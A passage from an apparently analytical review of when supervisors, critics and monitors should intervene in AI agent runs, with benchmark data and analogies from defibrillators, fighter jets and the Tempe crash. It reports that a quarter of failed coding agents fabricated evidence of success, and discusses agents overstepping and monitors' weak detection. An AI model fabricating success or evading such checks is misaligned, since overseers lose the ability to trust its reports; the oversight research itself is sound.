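- the disruption rate, *d* = *B*/*S*

The supervisor adds *C* successes and removes *B*, so the success rate changes by (*C* − *B*)/*N*. In terms of the three rates, this is

change in success = *p*·*r* − (1 − *p*)·*d*

which is the average intervention advantage over whole tasks, before any penalty for intervening. It is positive when *p*·*r* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*d*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so intervening helps only if

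*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of *d* to *r*. If a designer makes the trigger fire half as often and both rates halve, the supervisor's net effect also halves, but it does not change from helpful to harmful or the reverse.

In a pilot on 50 of ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes. At those rates, interventions raise the success rate only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time (0.56/0.68), as it did here. In 1,000 such runs, they would recover about 107 of the 893 failures and disrupt about 60 of the 107 successes, a net gain of 4.7 percentage points, which matches what Vasudev and colleagues measured.

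The match is guaranteed because *r* and *d* came from the same runs as the gain. The formula makes a prediction only when those rates are applied to new runs. On the full set of 202 ALFWorld tasks, the agent failed 94% of the time, and with the pilot's rates the formula predicts a gain of 8 points. That is the right direction but nearly three times the largest gain in the full test, 2.8 points, probably because the agent completed only a tenth of the pilot's 50 tasks, which left very few successes from which to estimate *d*.

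### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The supervisor in these tests was a critic, a small language model that Vasudev and colleagues trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94, meaning it scored a step from a failing run as riskier than a step from a successful run 94% of the time. The researchers tested two interventions, triggered when the predicted risk passed 60%. A rollback undid the agent's last action and let it try again. A warning left the action in place and added a message asking the agent to reconsider. They tested each with raw and with recalibrated risk scores, for four versions in total, and allowed up to three interventions per run.

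They tested agents built with three language models on ALFWorld, HotpotQA's multi-fact questions and GAIA's general assistant tasks, which require browsing and tools.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Change, best version | Change, worst version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −25.5 | −29.3 |
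| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | −30.0 | −34.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | +1.1 | −1.3 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | +0.5 | −0.8 |

The collapse of the MiniMax agent is far too large to be due to chance. The smaller losses on GAIA could be due to chance, because a test with only 30 tasks could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points. The 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld is statistically significant but smaller than the 4 points that test could reliably detect, so its direction is more believable than its size.

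Nearly all the harm came from interventions at the start. In every disruption the researchers traced, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps if left alone. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic objected. The agent then began searching, which set off further objections, and it ran out of steps without answering. On HotpotQA, the share of MiniMax runs that ended with no answer rose from 3% to 46%. Banning early interventions doesn't help in every setting, though. On ALFWorld, where Qwen's first attempts are usually wrong, allowing only late interventions removed the gain.

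The critic lowered Qwen's success on HotpotQA at all six thresholds the researchers tried, from 0.4 to 0.9. Success never got above 54%, against 57% with no critic. Intervening at random, at the critic's own rate, gave 49%, close to the critic's 51% at the standard threshold. A larger critic, with 14 billion parameters, predicted failure no better than the small one. More informative warnings, which the agent's own model wrote for the situation at hand, raised Qwen's success from 50% to 54% but cut MiniMax's from 37% to 25%.

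Vasudev and colleagues then calculated what a perfect critic could achieve on HotpotQA by intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. That sets *d* to zero and leaves a gain of *p*·*r*. They compared this gain with the gain from running the agent twice without interventions and always choosing the better finished run.

| Agent | Success alone | Intervention with perfect knowledge | Better of two finished runs |
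|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

A second run roughly doubles the computation, and the better result must still be identified. On tasks where one run had succeeded and the other had failed, the critic chose correctly on 7 of 11 for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. Neither ceiling is therefore easy to reach. The low ceiling for intervention still shows that better failure prediction could have added at most 4 to 8 points here. A more useful intervention might have added more, because the standard warning said only that the agent was likely to fail.

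### How many recoveries are luck

Agents often give different results on the same task from one run to the next, so some apparent recoveries would have happened on a second attempt even without help. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how many in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, using a simulated robot arm under a fixed policy. When the arm seemed to have stalled, a small neural network took over for 40 steps and then returned control. They ran each scene with this corrector, without it, and then without it again as a placebo.

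On a task that involved hitting a block with a hammer, the arm succeeded on its own 54% of the time. When the failed episodes were re-run with the corrector, 63.5% succeeded, but 43.2% succeeded when re-run without it, so only about 20 points of the apparent recovery rate were due to the corrector. The disruption rate was also misleading, because 29.1% of the successful episodes failed when re-run with the corrector, but 36.8% failed when re-run without it.

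Luck does not bias the net effect, because re-running an unchanged policy gains as many successes as it loses on average. The break-even condition therefore still works with the raw rates. By that condition, intervention helps when the arm fails more than 31% of the time (0.291/0.926). The arm failed 46% of the time, and the corrector raised success by 13.5 points (95% interval 9.4 to 17.7). The raw rates cannot show how many failures the corrector actually repaired.

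The same comparison casts doubt on the recoveries on HotpotQA, because an agent in a failing run did worse with the critic's help than it would have done with a fresh start. The perfect-knowledge figures imply that intervening rescued about 18% of Qwen's failed runs (7.7 points out of 43), while the best-of-two figures imply that running the task again rescued about 26% (11 out of 43). For MiniMax, the shares are about 11% for intervening and 31% for running the task again.

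### Intervening less often

*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents SURE-Act, a controller that decides what kind of action an agent should take next: asking the user, searching without changing anything, making a change the agent can undo, or making one it cannot. The agent still writes the message or command. To train the controller, the researchers tried every permitted kind of action from 1,036 points in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for tool use, much as Zhang and colleagues did in ALFWorld.

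When the controller overrode the agent at 93% of opportunities, the benchmark score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.071. The researchers then made the controller withdraw after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row, leaving the agent to complete the task alone. With this rule, the controller intervened at 23% of opportunities and the score rose by 0.034.

Training explains part of the difference. The controller learned the value of intervening once and then letting the agent act alone, so its estimates stop applying when it intervenes at nearly every step. The chess assistant's estimates had the same limit. The estimates were also noisy. When the researchers repeated the trials, the best action changed at 345 of 725 points.

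Across nine decision rules, those that intervened more often tended to score lower (correlation −0.77). But nine is a small sample, and the rules also differed in which actions they chose. Varying only the stopping rule is a fairer test. On 89 unfamiliar groups of tasks, letting the controller repeat itself more before withdrawing raised its intervention rate from 10% to 42% and reduced its gain in score from 0.036 to roughly zero.

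Liu and colleagues compared the learned controller with a fixed schedule that intervened about as often but always chose the same kind of action. The learned controller scored 0.020 higher, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.044, and 0.014 higher in a repeat, where the interval also included zero. The experiments therefore cannot separate the benefit of the controller's choices from the benefit of intervening about a quarter of the time. Even the gain over the unassisted agent is uncertain for new kinds of task, because the interval ran from −0.019 to 0.080 when the researchers resampled whole groups of related tasks.

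### When the agent improves and the trigger stays the same

Under the recovery and disruption condition, improving an agent can turn a helpful supervisor into a harmful one. Better actions lower the failure rate *p*, so if *r* and *d* stay the same, the supervisor has fewer failures to recover and more successes to disrupt. With the rates from the ALFWorld pilot, each ten-point fall in *p* makes the supervisor's net effect 6.8 points worse.

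| Failure rate alone | Failures prevented per 100 tasks | Successes lost per 100 tasks | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 10.7 | 6.2 | +4.5 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 11.2 | −1.6 |
| 60% | 7.2 | 22.4 | −15.2 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 33.6 | −28.8 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 50.4 | −49.2 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument also depends on three empirical premises. The first is that better actions lower *p*. They do if the tasks stay the same, but teams tend to give a better agent harder work, which raises the failure rate again.

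The premise that *r* and *d* stay fixed is much weaker. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on matched tasks with and without an upgrade to the harness, the software around the model. The upgrade returns error messages to the model and allows up to three retries. The rates below combine the four models.

| Test | Failure rate before | *r* | *d* | Break-even | Net change |
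|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 24% | 21% | 1% | 6% | +4.1 |
| Spreadsheet tasks | 71% | 11% | 10% | 48% | +4.8 |
| HotpotQA with search | 73% | 7% | 11% | 60% | +2.3 |
| Research-level mathematics | 58% | 12% | 18% | 60% | −0.5 |

The break-even point ranges from 6% to 60%. SQuAD has by far the lowest failure rate but one of the largest gains, because most of the answers the harness repaired there were in the wrong format. For the smallest model, the harness corrected 77% of the SQuAD failures that left a visible error and only 1% of those that didn't. An intervention that responds to a definite error can therefore be useful even for an agent that usually succeeds.

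Both rates can also change as the agent improves. A trigger based on a well-calibrated risk score fires less often on a better agent, so *d* should fall. A timer or a prompt that asks for approval of every command does not adjust, and a critic trained on the old agent's runs may not. Recovery might get harder because the remaining failures are the difficult ones. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three older models corrected 17% of its own errors, while the two weaker ones corrected 27% and 29%. Evidence from newer models suggests the opposite. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to review their own choices between computer-system designs. The review helped the strongest models but introduced new errors in several others.

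Liu and colleagues tested the effect of ability fairly directly by using the same type of controller with agents of three sizes. The smallest gained 0.058, the middle one 0.022 and the largest 0.025. The weakest agent's larger gain fits the argument and is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. However, the intervals overlap heavily, and the largest agent gained slightly more than the middle one.

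Jin and colleagues report the most striking case of help harming a better model, although the help was written instructions rather than a trigger. They took instructions that an automatic method had optimised for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and gave them to the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on HotpotQA questions with the relevant passages supplied fell from 62% to 14%. Most of its responses still contained the right answer, but the instructions made it fill the answer field with a worksheet. The richer harness didn't help, because a neatly formatted worksheet doesn't register as an error.

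A fixed trigger can stay useful if *d* falls much faster than *r*. But a team that upgrades its agent has no reason to assume this will happen, and should measure both rates again.

### When some failures are worse than others

The third premise is that all failures are equally bad. A wrong answer about a sitcom and a deleted home directory each count as one failure in *p*, and a designer may gladly lose several successes to prevent the deletion. If preventing a failure is worth *w* lost successes, intervening pays when

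*w* > (1 − *p*)·*d* / (*p*·*r*)

With the pilot's rates, if 40% of tasks would fail without intervention, interventions prevent 4.8 failures per 100 tasks and lose 33.6 successes. They are therefore worthwhile only if preventing one failure is worth losing at least seven successes. If 10% of tasks would fail, preventing one failure must be worth losing at least 42.

A high value of *w* is easy to assert and can be used to justify almost any intervention. It should apply only to the severe failures that the intervention prevents. Suppose that 1% of tasks end in deleted data and 39% in harmless failures. If interventions recover 12% of each, they prevent only 0.12 deletions per 100 tasks. Even counting the harmless failures they also prevent, they would be justified only if each deletion were at least about 240 times as bad as a lost success. If they prevent 90% of the deletions and still recover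 12% of the harmless failures, that threshold falls to about 32. A designer who wants to justify interventions by severity therefore needs a separate recovery rate for severe failures.

Interventions can also cause severe failures. In ToolSandbox, a critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. SURE-Act increased these errors, by about 2.2 percentage points on its development tasks, even as it raised the score. A run with a critical error scores zero, the same as a complete failure. If a critical error is worse than a complete failure by more than about one and a half times the value of a success, the 0.034 gain in score disappears. Every rule that lowered the score had fewer critical errors than the unassisted agent, so someone who cares mainly about preventing them might reverse the ranking.

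### Where to put the effort

Jin and colleagues took runs that Qwen3.5-9B had failed and compared the effect of switching to a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with that of using a better harness, which had error messages and retries. In 428 runs, Qwen had failed through errors such as a broken tool call or an answer in the wrong format. Of these, 33.5% succeeded with the better harness and 48.2% with the better model. In another 267 runs, Qwen had lacked a fact or declined to answer. Of these, 65.5% succeeded with the better model and 0.4% with the better harness.

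This is the strongest evidence for improving actions. An agent that doesn't know a fact gains nothing from another chance to state it. Improving actions also leaves fewer failures for any supervisor to catch. Even a perfect supervisor can add at most *p*·*r*, which was 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA.

However, the comparison favours the stronger model in two ways. GPT-5.6 Sol costs far more, so the test does not show what spending the same money on the harness would achieve. Counting only failed runs also ignores tasks that the small model gets right and the strong one gets wrong, which were common enough to matter. In one analysis, always using GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average score of 53.5 across the benchmarks. Trying both models on 20 labelled tasks from each benchmark, and switching only where the stronger one did better, gave 57.4 at 36% lower cost.

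The case for interventions is best when the designer cannot change the agent, which is the usual position of a company that rents its model from someone else. Sheng and colleagues left their robot's policy untouched and gained 13.5 points on the hammer task. An even simpler intervention did just as well. A timer fired at a set step and a script moved the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier, which raised success by 15.3 points with no training at all. (On three other tasks, neither the corrector nor the script had a detectable benefit, so the result is no licence to add a timer to everything.)

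The case for interventions is also strong when failures are rare but severe and a false alarm does little harm. Suppose the agent oversteps in one action out of 10,000. Anthropic's checking program wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions and misses 17% of oversteps, so it would make about 48 needless blocks for every overstep it prevents. After a block, the agent usually looks for another route, and 48 detours do far less harm than the loss of a home directory. The ratio would be terrible if each block ruined a task. Training the agent to overstep half as often would help, but one action in 20,000 would still overstep with nothing to stop it.

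A team can run a pilot to find out which case it is in, though the pilot may need to be large. Twenty tasks per benchmark were enough to choose between two very different models. Vasudev and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 tasks before turning on a critic. That many would reveal a collapse like MiniMax's but not a change of a few points. Sheng and colleagues found that even 324 pairs of runs could be too few. On one robot task, the corrector was clearly below break-even after the first 324 pairs but almost exactly at break-even after all 972.

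## When in a run to intervene

The break-even condition covers only whether a supervisor should be on for a whole task, but the same supervisor can help at one step and do harm at another. In the tests by Vasudev and colleagues, interventions in the first few steps caused nearly all the harm. So a supervisor that is worth having on average still has to choose when to intervene. Waiting usually brings more evidence about whether a run needs help, but it leaves less time for help to work.

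### Now, later or never

Intervening whenever the intervention advantage is positive is the right rule only if the supervisor can't intervene later. If it could also intervene at the next step, the value of letting the run continue should include the value of that option.

Suppose 40% of the runs that reach a certain point will fail if left alone. Intervening immediately rescues 80% of those but spoils 30% of the runs that would have succeeded. One step later, a test result shows which runs are failing, but intervening then rescues only 60% of them.

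| Supervisor's rule | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|
| Never intervene | 60% |
| Intervene now in every run | 74% |
| Wait one step, then intervene only in the failing runs | 84% |

The intervention advantage is already positive, at 14 points, yet waiting gains another 10. With *p* and *d* still standing for the failure and disruption rates, write *r*₀ for the recovery rate now and *r*₁ for the recovery rate after the wait. Waiting is better when

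(1 − *p*)·*d* > *p*·(*r*₀ − *r*₁)

The left side is the successes that waiting saves from a needless intervention, and the right side is the rescues lost to the delay. Here they are 0.18 and 0.08, so the supervisor should wait. If the recovery rate fell to 30% during the wait, the right side would be 0.20 and the supervisor should intervene immediately.

Evidence is rarely this clear. If the test result exposes only a share *q* of the failing runs, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the good ones, the condition becomes

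(1 − *p*)·*d*·(1 − *f*) > *p*·(*r*₀ − *q*·*r*₁)

With the original recovery rates, a test that detects half of the failing runs and never raises a false alarm gives 0.18, which is below the 0.20 needed to justify waiting. The supervisor should therefore stop waiting, even though most failing runs would still be recoverable a step later.

### Impulse control

Waiting can be best even when there is nothing left to learn. A shopkeeper who knows how many lamps are on the shelf still doesn't order a new one after every sale, because each delivery has a fixed cost. *Impulse control* is the mathematical study of such problems. The controller leaves a system alone most of the time and chooses when to make sudden changes, each of which has a fixed cost *K*, however small the change. Alain Bensoussan and Jacques-Louis Lions developed the general theory in the 1970s.

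Let *V*(*x*) be the lowest expected future cost from state *x*. The controller compares two numbers. The cost of waiting, *W*(*x*), is what the system costs over the next period plus the expected value of *V* in whatever state it reaches. The cost of acting now is *K* plus the value of *V* in the best state the controller could move to. So

*V*(*x*) = min{ *W*(*x*), *K* + min *V*(*y*) }

where the inner minimum is over the states *y* that the controller can reach. (If a larger change costs more, that cost goes inside the inner minimum.) The states in which waiting costs less form the *inaction region*. Some of them are visibly imperfect, and the controller should leave them alone anyway.

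The classic example is the stock rule that the economist Herbert Scarf analysed in 1960. Suppose that starting a week with *y* lamps costs a shop (40 − *y*)²/10 dollars, through lost sales when there are too few lamps and storage when there are too many. A delivery of any size costs $40. With 25 lamps the shop loses $22.50, which is less than the cost of a delivery, so it should wait. With 18 it loses $48.40, so it should order, and because the delivery charge is fixed, it should order all 22 lamps needed to get back to 40. At 20 lamps the loss equals the delivery charge. The rule therefore needs only two numbers, because the shop orders when stock falls below *s* = 20 and orders enough to reach *S* = 40.

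That calculation covers a single week. Scarf proved that the best rule keeps the same form over many weeks, although its two numbers change, provided that storage and shortage costs curve upwards. This needed proof because a delivery also affects later costs and the fixed charge puts bumps in the cost curve, which could in principle create several separate ordering zones. Under Scarf's condition, the bumps are never large enough for a shop with more than *s* lamps to save more than *K* by adding stock.

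How wide should the inaction region be? Take an underwater vehicle that is trying to hold its position along a line while currents push it about at random. Let σ² be the variance that its position gains each minute, let *a*·*x*² be the cost per minute of being *x* metres off, and let *K* be the cost of a thruster burn that returns it to the centre. If the vehicle waits until it is *b* metres off, a burn is needed every *b*²/σ² minutes on average, and the average cost per minute is

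*C*(*b*) = *a*·*b*²/6 + *K*·σ²/*b*²

The first term is the cost of being out of position and the second is the cost of the burns. The total is lowest at *b* = (6*K*σ²/*a*)^¼. Because of the fourth root, dividing the fixed cost *K* by sixteen only halves the distance at which the vehicle should act, so even a small fixed cost justifies letting the vehicle drift a good way before acting. The curve is also flat near its lowest point, so setting *b* 20% too wide raises the total by only about 7%.

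Deciding when to intervene in an agent's run is harder than in either example because the supervisor doesn't know the true state, the intervention may fail, and some states can't be reversed. Engineers had to set the delay explicitly in three physical systems, which differ mainly in how suddenly the chance to intervene disappears.

### Defibrillators that wait longer

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and responds to dangerous rhythms with a shock or a burst of rapid pacing. Untreated ventricular fibrillation kills within minutes, but other fast rhythms often stop by themselves or are harmless. In 2012 Moss and colleagues published MADIT-RIT in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a randomised trial that compared three ways of programming the devices in 1,500 patients who had them as a precaution.

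| Programme | Delay at 170–199 beats a minute | Delay at 200–249 | Delay at 250 or more | Patients given unneeded therapy | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second | 20% | 6.6% |
| High-rate | no therapy | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 4% | 3.2% |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 5% | 4.3% |

The delayed programme follows the pattern the theory recommends. It waits a minute when the rhythm is slow enough to tolerate, and hardly at all when the rhythm is likely to be fatal.

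Both alternatives cut unneeded therapy by about three quarters or more. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, a review, reports that patients in the high-rate group died at a little under half the conventional group's rate (hazard ratio 0.45). The evidence on deaths is weaker for the delayed group, because the 95% confidence interval for its hazard ratio in the original report was 0.30 to 1.02, which just includes 1, or no difference.

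The alternative programmes also delivered less therapy that doctors would have classed as appropriate, and patients came to no more harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many of the slower arrhythmias end by themselves, but describes the results as hypothesis-generating. So even when a device correctly detects an arrhythmia and the heartbeat returns to normal after therapy, the therapy may not have been needed. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a review of wearable defibrillators, likewise cautions against counting every successful treatment as a life saved.

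It is less clear why fewer patients died. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* (Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues, 2014) found that patients who had received an appropriate shock were about six times as likely to die. This doesn't show that the shocks were harmful, because failing hearts need more of them. The comparison between programmes is more reliable because patients were assigned to them at random. The conventional setting doubled the risk of death relative to the high-rate one (95% interval 1.06 to 3.71), but that estimate rests on 50 deaths in the two groups combined, and about a third of the deaths in the trial had no cardiac cause. The American College of Cardiology wondered whether the pacing bursts were harmful. Ruwald and colleagues found no increase in deaths among patients whose only therapy was appropriate pacing, but with an interval of 0.36 to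 2.88 they could easily have missed one.

Other trials also suggest that waiting longer reduces unneeded therapy. In PREPARE, slower detection and gentler settings were associated with a fall in the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17% to 9%, with no increase in fainting from arrhythmias. ADVANCE III randomly assigned patients to devices that reacted when 18 of the last 24 beats were fast or to devices that required 30 of 40. At 200 beats a minute, the second group's devices would wait at least nine seconds instead of five or six. The longer wait reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting.

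Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial on MADIT-RIT in which Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic said doctors should adopt "the guiding principle of waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias. The principle suits the trial's patients, for whom false alarms were common and a short delay was usually survivable. It is a poor general rule for deciding when to intervene, because waiting for certainty can take too long. The car discussed below, for example, has little more than a second to brake.

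### Ground collision avoidance at the last safe moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the company developed with the US Air Force and NASA, continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

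The system intervenes at the last moment when it can still prevent a collision. Its developers ranked their aims in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. A fighter pilot may have good reasons to dive towards the ground, and will switch the system off if it keeps taking control for no reason.

An F-16 diving at 200 metres a second, 30 degrees below the horizontal, loses 100 metres of height every second. By a rough calculation, it would lose about 100 metres in a one-second roll and another 135 metres in the pull-up, so the recovery has to begin no lower than about 235 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map. Starting earlier would save no more pilots, and would interrupt more of those who were about to pull up by themselves.

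In the waiting condition, *r*₀ and *r*₁ are nearly equal until the last safe moment, after which the recovery rate drops to zero. Late intervention is a good choice here only because that moment can be determined from the aircraft's physics and the manoeuvre is extremely reliable. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests were representative, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.2%.

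The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014, according to the latest tally. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an article about Israel's plan to install the system, attributes these figures to Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, who gave them in December 2026. Lockheed Martin's page has the same total. The Air Force's research laboratory gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots on an undated page, AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which is presumably older. These counts of lives saved are more convincing than a defibrillator's, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive is very unlikely to recover unaided. They don't include the crashes that the system failed to prevent or the times it pulled up needlessly, so they can't be used to calculate a recovery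 or disruption rate.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began what Uber called "action suppression". For one second it held back hard braking while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over, which left 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added the delay because the software raised false alarms, and braking hard for each one would also have been dangerous.

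The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, or 19 metres a second, so it was roughly 23 metres away when the delay began. A car braking hard from that speed, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 26 metres to stop, and brakes need a moment to respond. Immediate braking would therefore probably not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the speed of impact.

The software had already lost more time during the first four seconds, when it kept changing its classification of Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Waiting is worst when, as here, the evidence does not improve with time. Uber removed the delay after the crash. In its simulation of the same scene with revised software, the car began to brake more than four seconds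 before the original time of impact.

Uber's one-second delay used up five sixths of the 1.2 seconds the car had left, because its length was fixed regardless of the time remaining. A one-second delay is not unreasonable in itself, as the defibrillators waited up to sixty seconds.

### How long an AI agent's supervisor can wait

For software agents, no equation gives the last safe moment, so researchers have tried to measure it. The results pull in opposite directions.

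The case for waiting is that agents often correct themselves quickly. Among the 725 self-corrected errors that Duan and colleagues collected, the median time from error to recovery was two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks. The slowest recoveries took 78 steps in desktop tasks and 48 in web tasks. Duan and colleagues also built a program to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with about 70% for a general-purpose model given the same information. They didn't test any interventions, so it is unknown whether acting on these predictions would have helped.

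*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the case against waiting. It examines 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Annotators marked three points in each run: when the agent made the decisive error, when it could no longer get back on course, and when trouble first became visible. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. Half were beyond recovery by about step 12, and half showed visible trouble by about step 16.

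In one run, the agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed silently, and the agent took the lack of an error message to mean success. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to a version-control repository that wasn't there.

Zhao and colleagues measured the window within each run and found a median of one step. The medians are about five steps apart, but that difference doesn't give the typical window within a run. In 39% of the failed runs there was no window at all, while 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

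They also tested whether a monitor could have used the window. A language model read the beginning of each run, without knowing the outcome, and judged whether the run was already lost. It was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it flagged at most 8.7% of failures before the point of no return. If *q* in the waiting condition is that low, waiting for evidence is nearly the same as never intervening. Giving the monitor the task's requirements as well as the task's name raised the share of lost runs it recognised from 18% to 29%. Many of the errors in the runs were ignored requirements, which the monitor could not detect without seeing the requirements.

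As the researchers point out, "beyond recovery" means only that the agent did not recover. An outsider might still have rescued the run. Somebody who noticed the misplaced website at step 15, for example, could have moved it to the right folder. The deadline for an outside intervention may therefore be well after step 12, at least where nothing has been destroyed. Newer agents may well notice their errors sooner than the ones studied, which ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 and completed between 19% and 45% of the tasks.

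About 71% of successful runs contained at least one error that the agent corrected, and the median correction took five steps. A supervisor that always waited five steps would let the agent finish about half of those corrections, but by then most of the runs heading for failure would have passed the agent's own point of no return. No single delay therefore suits both successful and failing runs. It seems more promising to wait less for more dangerous errors, as the defibrillators do, with a delay of several steps for a wrong click and no delay for a command that deletes files.

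A supervisor that stops a run after the point of no return can't rescue the task, but it can still save computing time and prevent a false report. Past that point, 82% of the failed agents kept working, often repairing the wrong problem, and 26% fabricated evidence of success at some stage of the run.

### Checking every action before it runs

A supervisor's last chance to prevent an action's effects entirely is just before the agent carries it out. But the best evidence about an action is its result, which doesn't exist yet. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the Terminal-Bench one, despite the names) presents HiSentinel, which is meant to supply that evidence during training.

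HiSentinel is a small language model that examines each action a coding agent proposes. It can allow the action, redirect the agent with a short correction, or pause the run to ask a person for missing information or permission. During training, a much larger teacher model receives recorded runs, including what happened after each action, and judges whether an intervention was warranted. The small model receives only the run up to that point and the proposed action, and learns to reproduce the teacher's judgments. Training uses a teacher's judgment only if it is correct and the record of what happened next increased the teacher's confidence in it. A separate stage trains the small model to write useful corrections.

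The data consist of 6,923 proposed actions from recorded coding sessions. GPT-5.5 labelled them, with instructions to recommend an intervention only if it would improve the chance of finishing the task. People then reviewed the 2,252 interventions it recommended and rejected a quarter, most often because the agent could have recovered from the problem or was already dealing with it, or because it was too early to ask for human help. Even a strong model that could see the rest of the run tended to recommend intervening too often. The labels are still judgments, because each recorded run shows only one way the session could have continued.

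The developers tested HiSentinel on 50 software-repair tasks and on 100 tasks with important details removed. In the second set, a simulated user who knew the details answered the agent's questions.

| Coding agent | Repair tasks, alone | Repair tasks, with HiSentinel | Incomplete tasks, alone | Incomplete tasks, with HiSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
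| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

On the repair tasks, Qwen3-Coder's gain consists of eight tasks rescued and one spoiled. If the interventions made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The result is encouraging but fragile, because when the developers reused stored computations, which changed only 13 of 896 matched decisions, the number of completed tasks fell from 22 to 18. Sonnet's six-point gain is only three tasks and could easily be noise. Unlike Sheng and colleagues in their robot arm study, the developers didn't rerun the unassisted agent as a placebo, so some of the eight rescues may have been luck.

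The timing comparison is more persuasive. The HiSentinel paper also tests a supervisor that gave Qwen3-Coder feedback every five steps. That supervisor intervened 284 times, and the paper rates only three of those interventions as beneficial. It rescued one task and spoiled six. HiSentinel intervened 242 times, and the paper rates 109 of its interventions as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. The two supervisors differ in training as well as timing, so the gap can't be attributed to the fixed schedule alone, but the number of interventions clearly explains very little of it.

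Versions trained without the teacher's knowledge of the future raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the necessary interventions. They completed 34% to 36% of the repair tasks, compared with 44% for the full version. A needless redirect often does little harm at this point, because the action has not been executed and the agent can propose it again. In the terms used earlier, checking before execution keeps *r*₀ high and *d* low, which reduces the value of waiting for certainty.

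### Does a right moment exist?

All of this assumes that there is a right moment to intervene in a run. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, by Manvendra Modgil, gives a reason to doubt this. Its three annotators barely agreed on where a 56-action run called for intervention. They flagged eight, six and fifteen actions, and no action was flagged by all three. They also disagreed on the kind of intervention. One mostly wanted the agent to explain what was unclear to it, and never asked for a pause.

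The lack of an action flagged by all three annotators is unremarkable, because three people placing that many flags at random would agree on only about 0.25 actions on average. Comparing pairs of annotators is more informative. Two annotators shared three flagged actions, where chance would produce about one, while another pair shared none. The measure is also strict, because it counts flags on neighbouring actions as disagreement.

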